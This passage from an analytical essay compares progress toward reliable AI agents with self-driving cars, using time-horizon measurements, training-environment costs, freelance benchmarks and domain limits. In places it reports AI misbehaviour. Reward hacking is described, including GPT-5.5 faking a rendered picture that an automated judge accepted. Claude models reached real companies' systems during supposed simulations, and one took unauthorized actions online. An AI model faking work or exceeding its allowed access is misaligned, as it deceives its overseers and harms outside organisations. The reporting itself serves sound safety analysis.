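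Patel's best objection was about common sense. He argued that much of the work on driverless cars went into getting them to see reliably and to cope with slightly unfamiliar things, such as a person waving them on. General models already have some of this ability, so giving one a new job might be like moving a working driverless car to a new city, which is hard but doesn't take ten years.

Karpathy was only partly persuaded. He agreed that general models are more flexible than a driving system, and that a single-purpose system may even be harder to build. But he said nobody knows how much ability general models gain without training for a specific task, and that they still have many gaps. Patel's example now looks weaker, because thirteen months later Waymo issued a recall over hand signals, even though a vision-language model was advising its cars.

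They agreed more about delay. A driving model has to respond in a fraction of a second, which limits how large it can be. An agent preparing a report can take a minute over each step, so it can use a much bigger model. Karpathy thought this was roughly right, though he expected some limits on speed once companies provide AI for knowledge work on a large scale. In the cone test, general models needed several seconds for each order, which is far too slow for driving in traffic but would hardly matter when working on a spreadsheet.

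Agents are also easier to copy than driverless taxis, because another agent requires only computing power, not another car. Karpathy agreed that this should make agents spread faster, since bits are "a million times easier" than anything physical. But computing power can be expensive. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some AI researchers run up bills of $23,000 a day for coding agents. A week at that rate would cost more than a Waymo, assuming a Waymo costs $150,000. Most agents cost far less to run.

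Karpathy also warned that an empty driver's seat can be misleading, because self-driving companies have moved the person "to somewhere where you can't see them". He admitted he was guessing about Waymo's arrangements, and Waymo has few remote helpers, which supports only a weaker version of his claim. He also asked who the hidden worker would be for an agent. At present it is often the user, who reads the output, corrects it and restarts the agent.

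He also raised law, insurance and public opinion, but offered no answers. He asked what the agent equivalent would be of putting a traffic cone on a Waymo, as protesters in San Francisco did to immobilize robotaxis. Better models won't determine who pays when an agent orders the wrong goods, so these issues could delay agents even if Patel is right about everything else.

### Have they changed their minds?

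Karpathy soon thought much more highly of coding agents. According to 凤凰网's *Karpathy：全球见过AI真实能力的，只有5000人* (2026), a Chinese news article, he posted in December 2025 that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. By March 2026 he had almost stopped writing code by hand and was leaving most of it to agents. In May he joined Anthropic, the company that makes Claude.

Karpathy now relies on agents and works for a company that sells them. This is a large change, but it doesn't amount to withdrawing his forecast of a decade, which was about agents an employer could treat like an intern. A programmer who directs agents all day is still supervising them, so Karpathy has moved from the equivalent of driving by hand to the equivalent of Level 2, where the driver must still supervise the car.

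Patel hasn't become more confident in the new-city picture, and his later essays dwell on how much AI companies still spend training models for particular jobs.

### What a time horizon measures

The best-known measure of what AI agents can do is the 50% time horizon from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR pays skilled professionals to complete tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then gives the tasks to an AI agent and fits a curve showing how the agent's success rate falls as the tasks take people longer. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve reaches 50%.

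A two-hour horizon refers to how long a task takes people, not how long the agent works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents usually finish several times faster than people. The human times also come from people who are new to the project, so a two-hour task might take an experienced employee much less time.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By early 2026 the best models were becoming too capable for the test to measure reliably. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the test had few very long tasks, and that METR had often estimated how long these take humans instead of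 measuring it. Understanding AI reports that Cotra's colleague David Rein also stressed that the figure was "extremely noisy". In May 2026 METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's results in November, adding much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of tasks models can finish doubles about every 3.6 months.

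The growth rate of AI time horizons is more trustworthy than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short.

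Multiplying task length by the same factor also doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) examined 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks lasting from 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

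### Software is improving faster than Tesla's cars, but by how much?

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) compared AI progress in several fields. Time horizons in software, mathematics and science questions were doubling every two to six months, while the horizon for Tesla's driver-assistance system was doubling about every 20 months. At those rates, a tenfold increase would take 7 to 20 months in software and about five and a half years in Tesla's cars.

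METR couldn't give the cars a set of timed tasks, so it used the average distance between disengagements, when a driver takes over. The data came from a website that collects surveys and tracking-app readings. METR converted distance into time by assuming speeds of 30 mph in cities and 60 mph on highways, and weighted the two kinds of driving equally. It counted an hour without a disengagement as success at an hour-long task.

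If disengagements occur at a constant rate, the chance of driving for a time t without one is e^(−t/m), where m is the average time between them. This chance falls to one half at t = m × ln 2, or about 0.69m, so a car that averages an hour between disengagements has a 50% horizon of about 42 minutes.

This is weak evidence about how fast driving automation improves. People may use the system only where they expect it to work well, as METR acknowledges, and drivers may take over more or less readily as they get used to it. A takeover also doesn't mean the car would have crashed, since some people take over only because it is driving too slowly. METR considers it a bigger problem that Waymo was probably far ahead of Tesla but doesn't publish the data needed for the calculation.

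Karpathy's rough figure of one "nine" every two years at Tesla implies that failures fell to a tenth every two years, or halved about every seven months. That is nearly three times as fast as METR's figure, though for an earlier period.

The software figures have a different weakness. They come from benchmarks, whose tasks are well defined and simple to score, so developers can easily train models to do better on them. The driving figure comes from real roads, so some of the gap between the two fields may come from comparing test results with real-world results.

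METR's result for agents that operate a computer through its screen is a better test of Patel's new-city picture. These agents' time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning tasks, a much bigger drop than a competent driver would be expected to show in a new city. But the horizons were growing at a similar rate and were only about two years behind. Many of the failures were also basic. In one benchmark, more than 75% of sampled failures involved clicking in the wrong place, which is a problem with aim rather than rare events. A two-year delay is much closer to Patel's expectation than to a decade, at least for tasks with checkable results.

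### From 50% to 99%

Few employers would leave an agent unsupervised on work it gets wrong half the time. They need to know how long a task can be if the agent must succeed at least 99% of the time.

Errors add up quickly when every step of a task has to succeed. If each step succeeds with probability p, and failures are independent, all n steps succeed with probability pⁿ. At 99% per step, an agent completes a 10-step task about 90% of the time, but a 100-step task only about 37% of the time. To complete 100 steps with 99% reliability, it needs about 99.99% reliability on each step.

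This calculation underestimates an agent that can find and repair its own mistakes. If the agent fixes nine out of ten, its success rate over 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. On long tasks, an agent that is good at noticing its mistakes can therefore outperform one that makes somewhat fewer.

Toby Ord, in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, applied similar reasoning to METR's data in May 2025. Ord, a philosopher, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a person would need for the task. If T₅₀ is the 50% horizon, then:

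chance of success on a task of length t = 2^(−t/T₅₀)

Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work. The task length an agent can complete with success rate p is T₅₀ × ln p / ln 0.5, where T₅₀ is the length it completes half the time. An agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours therefore has a 99% horizon of about 14 minutes, or 1/69 as long.

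The model also predicts that the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% one. Kwa and colleagues found that it was only about a fifth. In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the assumption of a constant failure rate. Another researcher had fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data:

chance of success = 2^(−(t/T₅₀)ᵏ)

With k = 1, this is Ord's original model. With k below 1, the failure rate falls as the task goes on, and the estimates for AI agents clustered around 0.6. That makes very long tasks more achievable than Ord first thought. But for the same 50% horizon, more failures come early, so agents are less reliable on short tasks.

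METR uses a third curve in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), which gives the horizon at success rate p as T₅₀ × (1/p − 1)^(1/β), where T₅₀ is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls with task length. The table applies all three curves to an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours, with β chosen so that the 80% horizon is a fifth as long.

| Success rate | Constant failure rate | METR's curve | Falling failure rate, k = 0.6 |
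|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 80% | 5.2 hours | 3.2 hours | 2.4 hours |
| 99% | 14 minutes | 5 minutes | 50 seconds |
| 99.9% | 83 seconds | 19 seconds | 1 second |

The curves nearly agree at 80%, where METR has data, and differ widely beyond it. The size of the gap depends on the slopes. In the fits Ord discusses, the falling-rate curve gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as METR's. Ord slightly prefers the falling-rate curve but calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain". The one-second figure is not a realistic description of an agent. And if tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI, as Fithian found, the difference between 5 and 14 minutes may mean very little.

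METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because it would need many more tasks, and very short ones, which are hard to design and time. Faulty tasks would also distort the result, since a perfect agent will appear to fail 1% of the time if one task in 100 has a wrong answer key. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow at about the same pace as the 50% horizon. If they do, and if the 3.6-month doubling continues, each new nine of reliability would take about a year under Ord's original model. That would be half Karpathy's rough figure for Tesla, but nobody has measured how long agents take to gain a nine.

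The failure rate may also fall because some tasks are beyond the agent while others are easy for it. METR found that GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes, succeeded every time on about a third of tasks between 90 minutes and 3 hours long, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An employer who could identify the tasks that GPT-5 always solved could rely on it for much longer work than one who knew only its average performance.

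But succeeding "every time" is weak evidence of reliability, because METR usually runs an agent on each task only six times. An agent that succeeds at a task 90% of the time has a 53% chance of succeeding on all six attempts. Identifying the tasks an agent can do reliably would take far more attempts.

### What happens in ordinary work?

OpenAI's own researchers provide a comparison outside the benchmarks. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company estimated how often its coding agents finish real research tasks without help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these figures:

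| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These figures count how often a person stepped in, so they are closer to Tesla's disengagements than METR's benchmark is. They suggest that agents are improving faster than Tesla's cars did. The agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March, so their horizon at those success rates more than doubled in seven months.

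They also support Ord's change of mind. If the failure rate were constant, an agent that succeeds at 46% of tasks would succeed at about 21% of tasks twice as long, but OpenAI's agents succeeded at 35%.

The success rates are low for unsupervised work. Even in the shorter group, someone had to help with more than half the tasks. Success also varied greatly with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Both kinds of work belong to the same field and the same company, so such a large gap between them is not good evidence for the new-city picture.

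Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what agents can do at work. Naam extrapolates METR's chart to get an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best model on September 1. The estimates for real tasks are about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, which are 133 and 177 times shorter. This comparison isn't quite fair, because it compares the best available model with whatever the companies' staff were using. When Naam corrects for this, the ratios fall to 33 and 41.

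Even those ratios may exaggerate the gap. Naam derives the benchmark horizons from a general index of AI capability, not from METR's own tests of each model. As Naam discusses, some real research tasks may also be impossible for anyone. A researcher may also interrupt an agent just because they have a better idea. But these problems would have to account for a very large difference, and METR itself found that agents do much worse when people judge their work as a whole than when it is scored automatically.

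Models are particularly weak at work without a clear right answer. METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model by trial and error when a computer can check the result, but they have no such automatic check for whether a research idea is good.

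### Which agent tasks are most like driving?

AI agents are in the same position as self-driving cars on some tasks but not on others. This depends mostly on whether someone can undo an error, whether someone can check the work before it takes effect, and whether anything limits the damage.

| Task | Can someone undo an error? | Can someone check the work first? | Is the damage limited? |
|---|---|---|---|
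| Drafting a letter for a person to sign | Yes | Yes, by reading it | Yes |
| Changing a test copy of a program | Yes | Mostly, by running tests | Yes |
| Shopping and sending email for a user | Most purchases, but not emails | Yes, if the user approves each action | Partly, with a spending limit |
| Changing software that millions of people use | Yes, but not a data leak | Partly, since tests miss some security holes | No |
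| Driving a taxi | No | No, there isn't time | To one crash at a time, though other cars may share the fault |

A bad draft of a letter wastes only a few minutes of the reader's time, so an agent can be useful for drafting long before it is 90% reliable. Writing software that millions of people use is more like driving, and Karpathy pointed out that it is worse in one respect, because one mistake can affect everyone at once. But developers can usually test a change for days before releasing it, whereas a car has to act immediately.

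The consumer agents that companies began selling in 2026 fall in between. They can spend money and send email from a user's accounts. Suppose someone asks such an agent to buy a birthday present for a sister and tell the rest of the family about it, which takes 30 steps. If the agent gets each step right 99.9% of the time, it completes the errand 97% of the time. Most of the failures are minor, such as buying a sweater in the wrong size, which the user can return. But if the agent includes the sister in the email, it spoils the surprise, and the user can't undo that.

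The user could approve every purchase and message, but that would turn the agent into something like driver assistance, with the same risk that the person stops paying attention. Unlike a car on a freeway, an agent can leave an odd request until the evening and ask the user then. This makes rare situations much less dangerous, if the agent recognizes them as odd.

Strangers can also email the agent to trick it into paying them or revealing private information. Driverless cars encounter many unusual things, but few are intended to deceive them.

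How reliable an agent needs to be depends on the errand. As a rough rule, checking an action is worthwhile if the chance of an error, multiplied by the cost of that error, exceeds the cost of checking. If a check takes 30 seconds of a user's time, valued at $30 an hour, and catches every error, it costs 25 cents.

| Action | Assumed cost of an error | Success rate at which checking stops being worthwhile |
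|---|---|---|
| Ordering household goods | $10 | 97.5% |
| Sending a routine email | $25 | 99% |
| Transferring savings | $5,000 | 99.995% |

If we judge readiness by comparing the cost of an agent's errors with the cost of checking its work, the same agent could be ready to order soap years before it is ready to move someone's savings. This comparison doesn't work where an error could kill someone, since few people would accept a death because checking would have cost more.

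The standard for transferring savings is one error in 20,000. By the rule of three, an agent would have to make about 60,000 transfers without a mistake to show with 95% confidence that it meets this standard. A developer could run that many with play money in a few days, while a car company can't stage hundreds of millions of miles of driving on real roads. But the practice transfers would include only the mix-ups and frauds that the developer had thought of, and a swindler who found a new kind of fraud could try it on every user's agent the same day.

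## Do general agents need training data for each job?

AI companies already spend heavily to teach agents particular kinds of work. They hire accountants, doctors and lawyers to write practice tasks and buy working copies of programs such as Excel and Slack for agents to practice in. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (2026), Brendan Foody predicts that every job will need its own agents. He runs Mercor, which supplies the experts, so he has an interest in this being true. Alternatively, a model that has practiced enough different jobs may pick up the rest without special training.

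### How an agent practices office work

To make a model better at spreadsheets, a developer needs a training environment, which is a simulated workplace where the model can act and a computer can check the result. The environment might be a copy of Excel loaded with a company's sales records. An accountant writes a task, such as making a table of revenue by region, and supplies a correct answer. The model tries the task many times, and a program called a grader scores each attempt. The developer's software then adjusts the model to make the actions in successful attempts more likely.

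The model learns from the differences between attempts. A simple version of the method weights each attempt by its score minus the group's average. If a success scores 1, a failure scores 0, and 16 of 64 attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success has a weight of +0.75 and each failure −0.25. If all 64 succeed or all 64 fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing.

Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI labs and environment companies for a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI. Several wanted the model to succeed at a task at least 2% to 3% of the time at the start of training. At a 2% success rate, 64 attempts have a 73% chance of including at least one success, compared with 6% at a 0.1% success rate. One person suggested moving on to harder tasks once the model succeeds about 70% of the time.

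This works well for teaching new skills but poorly for removing rare mistakes. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time isn't close to working unsupervised. A mistake that happens once in 10,000 attempts has only a 0.6% chance of showing up in a group of 64, so the model will rarely get a chance to learn from it, which was also a problem for driverless cars.

The grader can also be wrong. Models sometimes score well without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, a coding agent might look up the answer in a later version of the same project. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named this as a top concern. OpenAI stopped using a popular coding test after finding serious problems in 59.4% of the 138 tasks it checked, according to 硅星人Pro's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a Chinese article about companies that sell training data.

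Good training tasks are easiest to produce in software. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Dylan Patel, 2026) describes a project that automatically filtered 450,000 code changes from GitHub and got 21,336 usable tasks. This was possible because programmers had already written tests to check their changes. Accountants and lawyers rarely create similar tests for their work, which may be one reason agents are much better at software than at other office work.

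### What the practice costs

The computing needed to train a model on a task can cost more than the task itself. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* assumes 64 attempts per task, each using 500,000 tokens at $15 per million. Using a task once then costs $480, and using it five times costs $2,400. Mechanize sells training environments and uses this estimate to argue for buying expensive ones. Experts' time is also expensive, as PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) shows.

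| Item | Reported price | Source |
|---|---|---|
| One task | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 | Barber and Denain |
| Copy of a website | About $20,000 | Kourabi and Patel |
| High-quality copy of Slack | About $300,000 | Barber and Denain |
| Computing for one task | About $2,400 | Mechanize |
| An hour of a lawyer's time | $400 | PYMNTS |

The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on training environments over a year (cited in Barber and Denain). At $200 to $2,000 per task, $1 billion would buy between 500,000 and 5 million tasks. Mercor's revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of another report by The Information. About 91% of that revenue came from companies that build AI models, and Mercor pays roughly two-thirds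 of its revenue to its experts.

Kourabi and Patel put the annual revenue of Surge, a competitor, at close to $1 billion. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* cites a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese labs spend about $500 million a year with American data companies. Some of these figures overlap, but they suggest that AI companies spend a few billion dollars a year on outside experts and environments, much less than they spend on computing. Barber and Denain give a projection of about $19 billion for OpenAI's research and development computing in 2026.

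Waymo raised far more than $1 billion to automate one job, while Anthropic's $1 billion budget would cover many. GDPval, OpenAI's test of office work, includes 44 occupations. An even split would give each about $23 million, less than 2% of what Pony.ai raised before it went public. This comparison understates the cost of automating a job with an agent, because the $23 million excludes computing and nobody has shown that it would make an agent reliable enough to work alone.

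AI companies seem to be paying mostly for training environments where agents practice ordinary work, such as filing an expense report or updating a customer's record. Unlike Waymo's recordings, which include events that nobody had thought of, these environments contain only what their makers put in. The spending is therefore good evidence that agents benefit from training on common tasks, but weak evidence about how much rare-event data they will need.

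### Would a good learner need all these lessons?

Patel argued in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that this spending is a sign of how badly models generalize. If models were about to learn on the job as people do, without rehearsing every program they might ever use, teaching them Excel in advance would be pointless. If they can't learn on the job, advance training won't be enough to automate whole jobs, because each workplace requires its own skills.

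Patel gives the example of a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. An AI researcher told the biologist that training a model for this would be easy. Patel replies that the model would have to learn how one laboratory prepares its slides, and the laboratory would then need another model for the next small task. A human assistant is valuable because nobody has to set up a training program for each small task.

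One reply is that it's cheaper to teach a model a skill once than to have every copy learn it again. Suppose it costs $1 million to train a model to use a payroll program, and the training saves 10 cents of wasted effort per use. The training pays for itself after 10 million uses. An AI company that expected more uses than that would buy the training even if the model could learn the program by itself in an hour. Patel accepts this for common tools such as web browsers, but thinks people underestimate how much of a job is specific to one company.

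If shared lessons are worth buying whether or not models generalize well, the AI labs' spending is weak evidence of how well their models generalize. Patel's point about company-specific skills is stronger, because an AI company can't spread the cost of learning one laboratory's slides over millions of users.

People are also expensive to train. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz made this point in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, replying to an earlier essay by Patel. An American doctor needs a college degree, four years of medical school and then a residency. An AI company that paid for equivalent training could give the result to every copy of its model.

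Another possibility is that practicing many different jobs teaches a model how to learn. A reader commenting on the December essay at the Dwarkesh Podcast site suggested that today's piecemeal lessons might eventually produce on-the-job learning. The reader proposed testing this by checking whether models trained in more environments pick up new tasks faster. Patel later described this idea as the labs' main research bet, with millions of checkable tasks in thousands of environments leading to general problem-solving.

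### Why a task must be repeatable

In 2026, Patel explained more precisely where he expects this training to work poorly. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, he argues that developers must be able both to check the result and to restart a task from the same point thousands of times, so they can find out which actions made the difference.

The results of a coding task can be checked, and a thousand agents can each practice on an identical copy of a program. An order on Amazon is also easy to check, but Amazon would block a thousand agents practicing on its checkout page. Developers can build a copy of the site instead, but they can't copy an election, a court case or a new business, where the result may take months and nobody can go back and try again.

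Patel's main example was computer use, in which an agent works a computer through its screen. Progress there had been much slower than in coding, even though results are easy to check. The example quickly became outdated. On OSWorld-Verified, a test of 369 desktop tasks, gentic.news gives a human score of 72.4%. Several systems had exceeded that score by August 2026, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*. Agents still have trouble with OSWorld 2.0, a newer test with longer tasks. The scores below come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* and a leaderboard kept by Steel.

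| Test | Agent | Score |
|---|---|---|
| OSWorld-Verified | Claude Fable 5 | 86.0% |
| OSWorld-Verified | Intelligence-Indeed Agent, the highest scorer | 90.2% |
| OSWorld 2.0, with partial credit | GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.7% |
| OSWorld 2.0, with partial credit | GPT-6 Astra | 72.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0, with partial credit | Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.9% |
| OSWorld 2.0, strict scoring | Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% |

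Anthropic changed some of the tasks and grading for Claude Fable 5.1, so its scores aren't directly comparable with the others. The gap between its own two scores is more informative, because an agent that completes three-quarters of a tax return hasn't finished the job. Agents are also getting faster. Astra takes about 40 minutes per task, and Sol takes about 75.

This progress is consistent with Patel's explanation, because he expected computer use to improve once developers had enough good copies of software for models to practice on. OpenAI had bought copies of hundreds of websites by January 2026, according to Kourabi and Patel, and AI models can increasingly build such copies themselves. Mowshowitz had argued in 2025 that computer use would be an ordinary training problem, since even a tax return breaks down into small steps that a computer can check. The scores support his view for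 software that developers can copy, but they don't show whether the same training would help an agent win a court case.

### Does practice at one job help with another?

A direct test would train a model on some occupations, try it on others, and compare it with a copy that had no such training. AI companies could run this test, but they usually keep their training tasks secret, so outsiders can't tell which tasks are new to a model. In the closest experiment so far, Physical Intelligence's robot model π0.7 did much worse at new tasks when researchers removed the most varied part of its training data.

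The evidence about office work is less direct and mixed. One founder told Barber and Denain that math tasks are easy to make but don't transfer as well to other skills. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has remarked that a model may get worse when it has to handle longer inputs than it was trained on. Patel takes this as another hint that practice at short tasks may not fully prepare a model for long ones, and so may not prepare it to build a company, though he admits he may be reading too much into the remark.

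Results from ARC-AGI-3, a test that requires a model to learn unfamiliar patterns as it goes, support the other side. MindStudio, a software company, cites a score of 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, while OpenAI reports 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra. The higher score is strong evidence that a model can work out new rules by itself. But the test is a simulation with clear results, where Patel would expect training to work best.

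Test scores suggest that a general model's skills carry over unevenly to realistic work. In OpenAI's GDPval test, experts compare a model's work with a professional's on tasks such as preparing slides for a client. GPT-5.2 won or tied about 71% of the time. On the Remote Labor Index, which uses complete freelance projects, the same model matched the professional on only 2.5% of projects.

### How agents do on complete freelance projects

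Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* tests agents on 240 projects from freelancers on the website Upwork, including product designs, animations and data analysis. The typical project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, though a few large ones raise the average price to $633. Human evaluators compare the agent's files with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work.

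*Remote Labor Index* (2025) introduced the test and reported that the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported that Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8% by July 2026. That is about 38 of 240 projects, so allowing for chance, the true rate is probably between 12% and 21%. These results predate GPT-6 Astra.

Part of the improvement came from a better setup. The original test let an agent spend $30 per project, while Claude Fable 5 could spend $150. The evaluators also added a second agent to criticize the first one's work until it was good enough or the money ran out. If every project used the full $150, each accepted one would cost about $950, which is about 50% more than the average professional's price. The client would also have to sort the acceptable work from the rest.

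All but ten of the projects are private, so developers have had little chance to train on them. They could still have trained on similar work, such as other animations. The rise from 2.5% to 15.8% is therefore good evidence that skills carry over to new projects, but not that they carry over to new occupations.

The agents also did no worse on projects that took people longer, unlike in METR's time-horizon results. They could finish some digital art or coding work in minutes that would take a person hours, but they couldn't transcribe music, which a skilled person can do quickly. If this is because developers have given them more practice at coding than at music, an agent may need separate training for many kinds of work. It could also be because models are still bad at interpreting sound.

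One of the projects shows why automatic grading is risky. The client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 produced a crude 3D model, then used an image generator to fake a good-looking picture of the room. The automated judge that the Center for AI Safety built to replace its human evaluators accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while the human evaluators accepted 6.25%. A developer who trained agents with such a judge would reward some of them for faking their work.

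Even a perfect score wouldn't mean that agents could replace freelancers. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks in tests like these are well defined and mostly self-contained. The Remote Labor Index also leaves out any project that requires talking to the client, which is often how a freelancer learns what the client wants.

### Who holds the records of real work?

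Records of real work could provide the unusual cases that experts don't think to write down. A car company gets its records by driving on public roads, but most records of office work belong to employers and software companies.

Google is in a strong position to train agents because it owns Gmail, Docs and Sheets and can see how hundreds of millions of people use them. Kourabi and Patel think it is mostly internal politics that stops Google from training on this data. Google has also made it harder for others to collect data from its products. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, has trained competitive models on its customers' activity without a large lab's resources.

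Other companies can buy records. 硅星人Pro reports that the founder of a profitable app asked a friend at the Chinese lab DeepSeek for technical advice, and the friend suggested giving up the product and selling its data. A record of one user's actions sells for 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440), and a complete recording of someone doing a piece of work can sell for about 10,000 yuan (nearly $1,500). Labs pay experts similar amounts for an invented task.

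Developers can't buy much of the most useful data. A law firm can't hand over its clients' files just because its agent misread one, and a hospital can't freely share patients' records. Removing names helps, but the details of an unusual case may still identify the client, and developers need unusual cases most. An employer's contract may also forbid training on its data, to keep its methods out of a model that its competitors use.

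AI companies have the same worry about their own secrets. Kourabi and Patel report that several labs mostly stopped buying from Scale AI after Meta invested in it, to keep Meta from seeing what data they wanted. Mercor later had four terabytes of data leaked and faced a class-action lawsuit, and Meta suspended its work with the company.

### Can agents learn from the work they do?

Patel thinks AI companies are wasting their best data. He estimates that labs use 30% to 50% of their computing power to serve users, and almost none of that work improves the model. He compares the model to a brilliant graduate student who has never been allowed to take an internship. An agent that learned from its daily work would give its maker a data flywheel like Waymo's, in which using the product generates data that improves it.

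A few products already learn from how people use them. Cursor's Tab model suggests edits to programmers and learns from which ones they accept. It handles more than 400 million requests a day, but it learns the same skill from all its users. One company's accounts department produces far less data, and current training methods need many examples.

A model can learn quickly within a session by keeping everything it has seen in its working memory, but this takes a lot of space. Llama 3 70B, an older model that Patel uses as an example, needs 320 kilobytes per token. An hour of video is about a million tokens, so storing it would take about 320 gigabytes.

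Patel describes a way to make such lessons permanent. For example, an agent might spend a week in an accounts department. With the whole week in memory, it can then predict the right next step better than a new copy could, and the developer trains the new copy to make the same predictions. This method needs no automatic grader, but the agent must have learned the right things during the week. Patel also suggests that an agent could build a simulation of its workplace and practice there overnight. He calls this much more speculative, since an office is harder to simulate than a board game.

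Mowshowitz quotes Ryan Greenblatt's reply to Patel's earlier essay. Greenblatt sees no basic barrier to learning this way. He thinks models are worse than people at learning from each example and at judging their own work, but are improving at both.

Judging the work may be the harder problem. Waymo can usually tell from a recording whether its car braked too late. Patel imagines that a user would give an agent a thumbs-up or thumbs-down at the end of the week, but a user who looked only at GPT-5.5's bathroom picture would probably have approved it. A mistake in a company's accounts might not be found until an audit the next year, by which time the agent would have already learned to repeat it.

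Patel also doubts that the millionth agent working as a consultant would see much that the others had missed. A reader replied that many jobs have a long tail, so even the billionth AI researcher might come across something important. Both could be right. Under the long-tail formula for driving, with a = 2, cutting the share of unfamiliar situations by a factor of 10 takes 100 times as much experience. An AI company can run 100 times as many agents without building any cars, but only if its customers have that much work for them and let the company keep the records.

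## Which safety practices from driverless cars apply to agents?

An agent will meet cases that its training didn't cover, however much it practices. Driverless cars have the same problem, so companies and regulators limit the harm by restricting where the cars drive, watching them closely at first, and blocking dangerous maneuvers. Developers can apply versions of all these methods to agents. The methods fit best in jobs such as medicine, where the law already requires a license, and worst for an all-purpose agent that can write to anyone and spend money anywhere.

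### Keeping an agent inside its domain

Just as a car's operational design domain limits the conditions it can drive in, an agent's would specify which jobs it can do, for whom, and on which computer systems.

Utah approved a domain of this kind in October 2026, when it let Nolla Health's AI write patients' first prescriptions for acne. The pilot lasts one year and covers only mild-to-moderate acne, according to TechSpot's *Utah will become first state to let AI examine patients* (2026). The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) waives the state's usual rules only for the services in Nolla's proposal.

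Specifying the domain a system should operate in doesn't keep the system inside it. In September 2026 Anthropic described four incidents in which its Claude models got into other organizations' real computer systems during cybersecurity exercises that were supposed to be simulations. According to their instructions, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The instructions also didn't specify which systems were part of the exercise.

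The models could not reliably tell whether they had left the simulation. One tested whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a replica. Another recognized that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because its systems were reachable and the name matched. A car can check its satellite position against a map of permitted roads, but an agent often has only the text and files it can read, which may look much the same inside and outside its domain.

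Anthropic believes the incidents wouldn't have happened if the test environments had been offline as intended. But some agents need the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, in which a Claude model took unauthorized actions online after the testers had deliberately given it internet access. An agent that works online needs a narrower limit, such as a list of systems it can change, and software outside the model should enforce that list.

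### Does a general agent do too many things for a fixed domain?

A taxi does one job, but people ask a general agent to do thousands, and nobody could write a separate domain for each.

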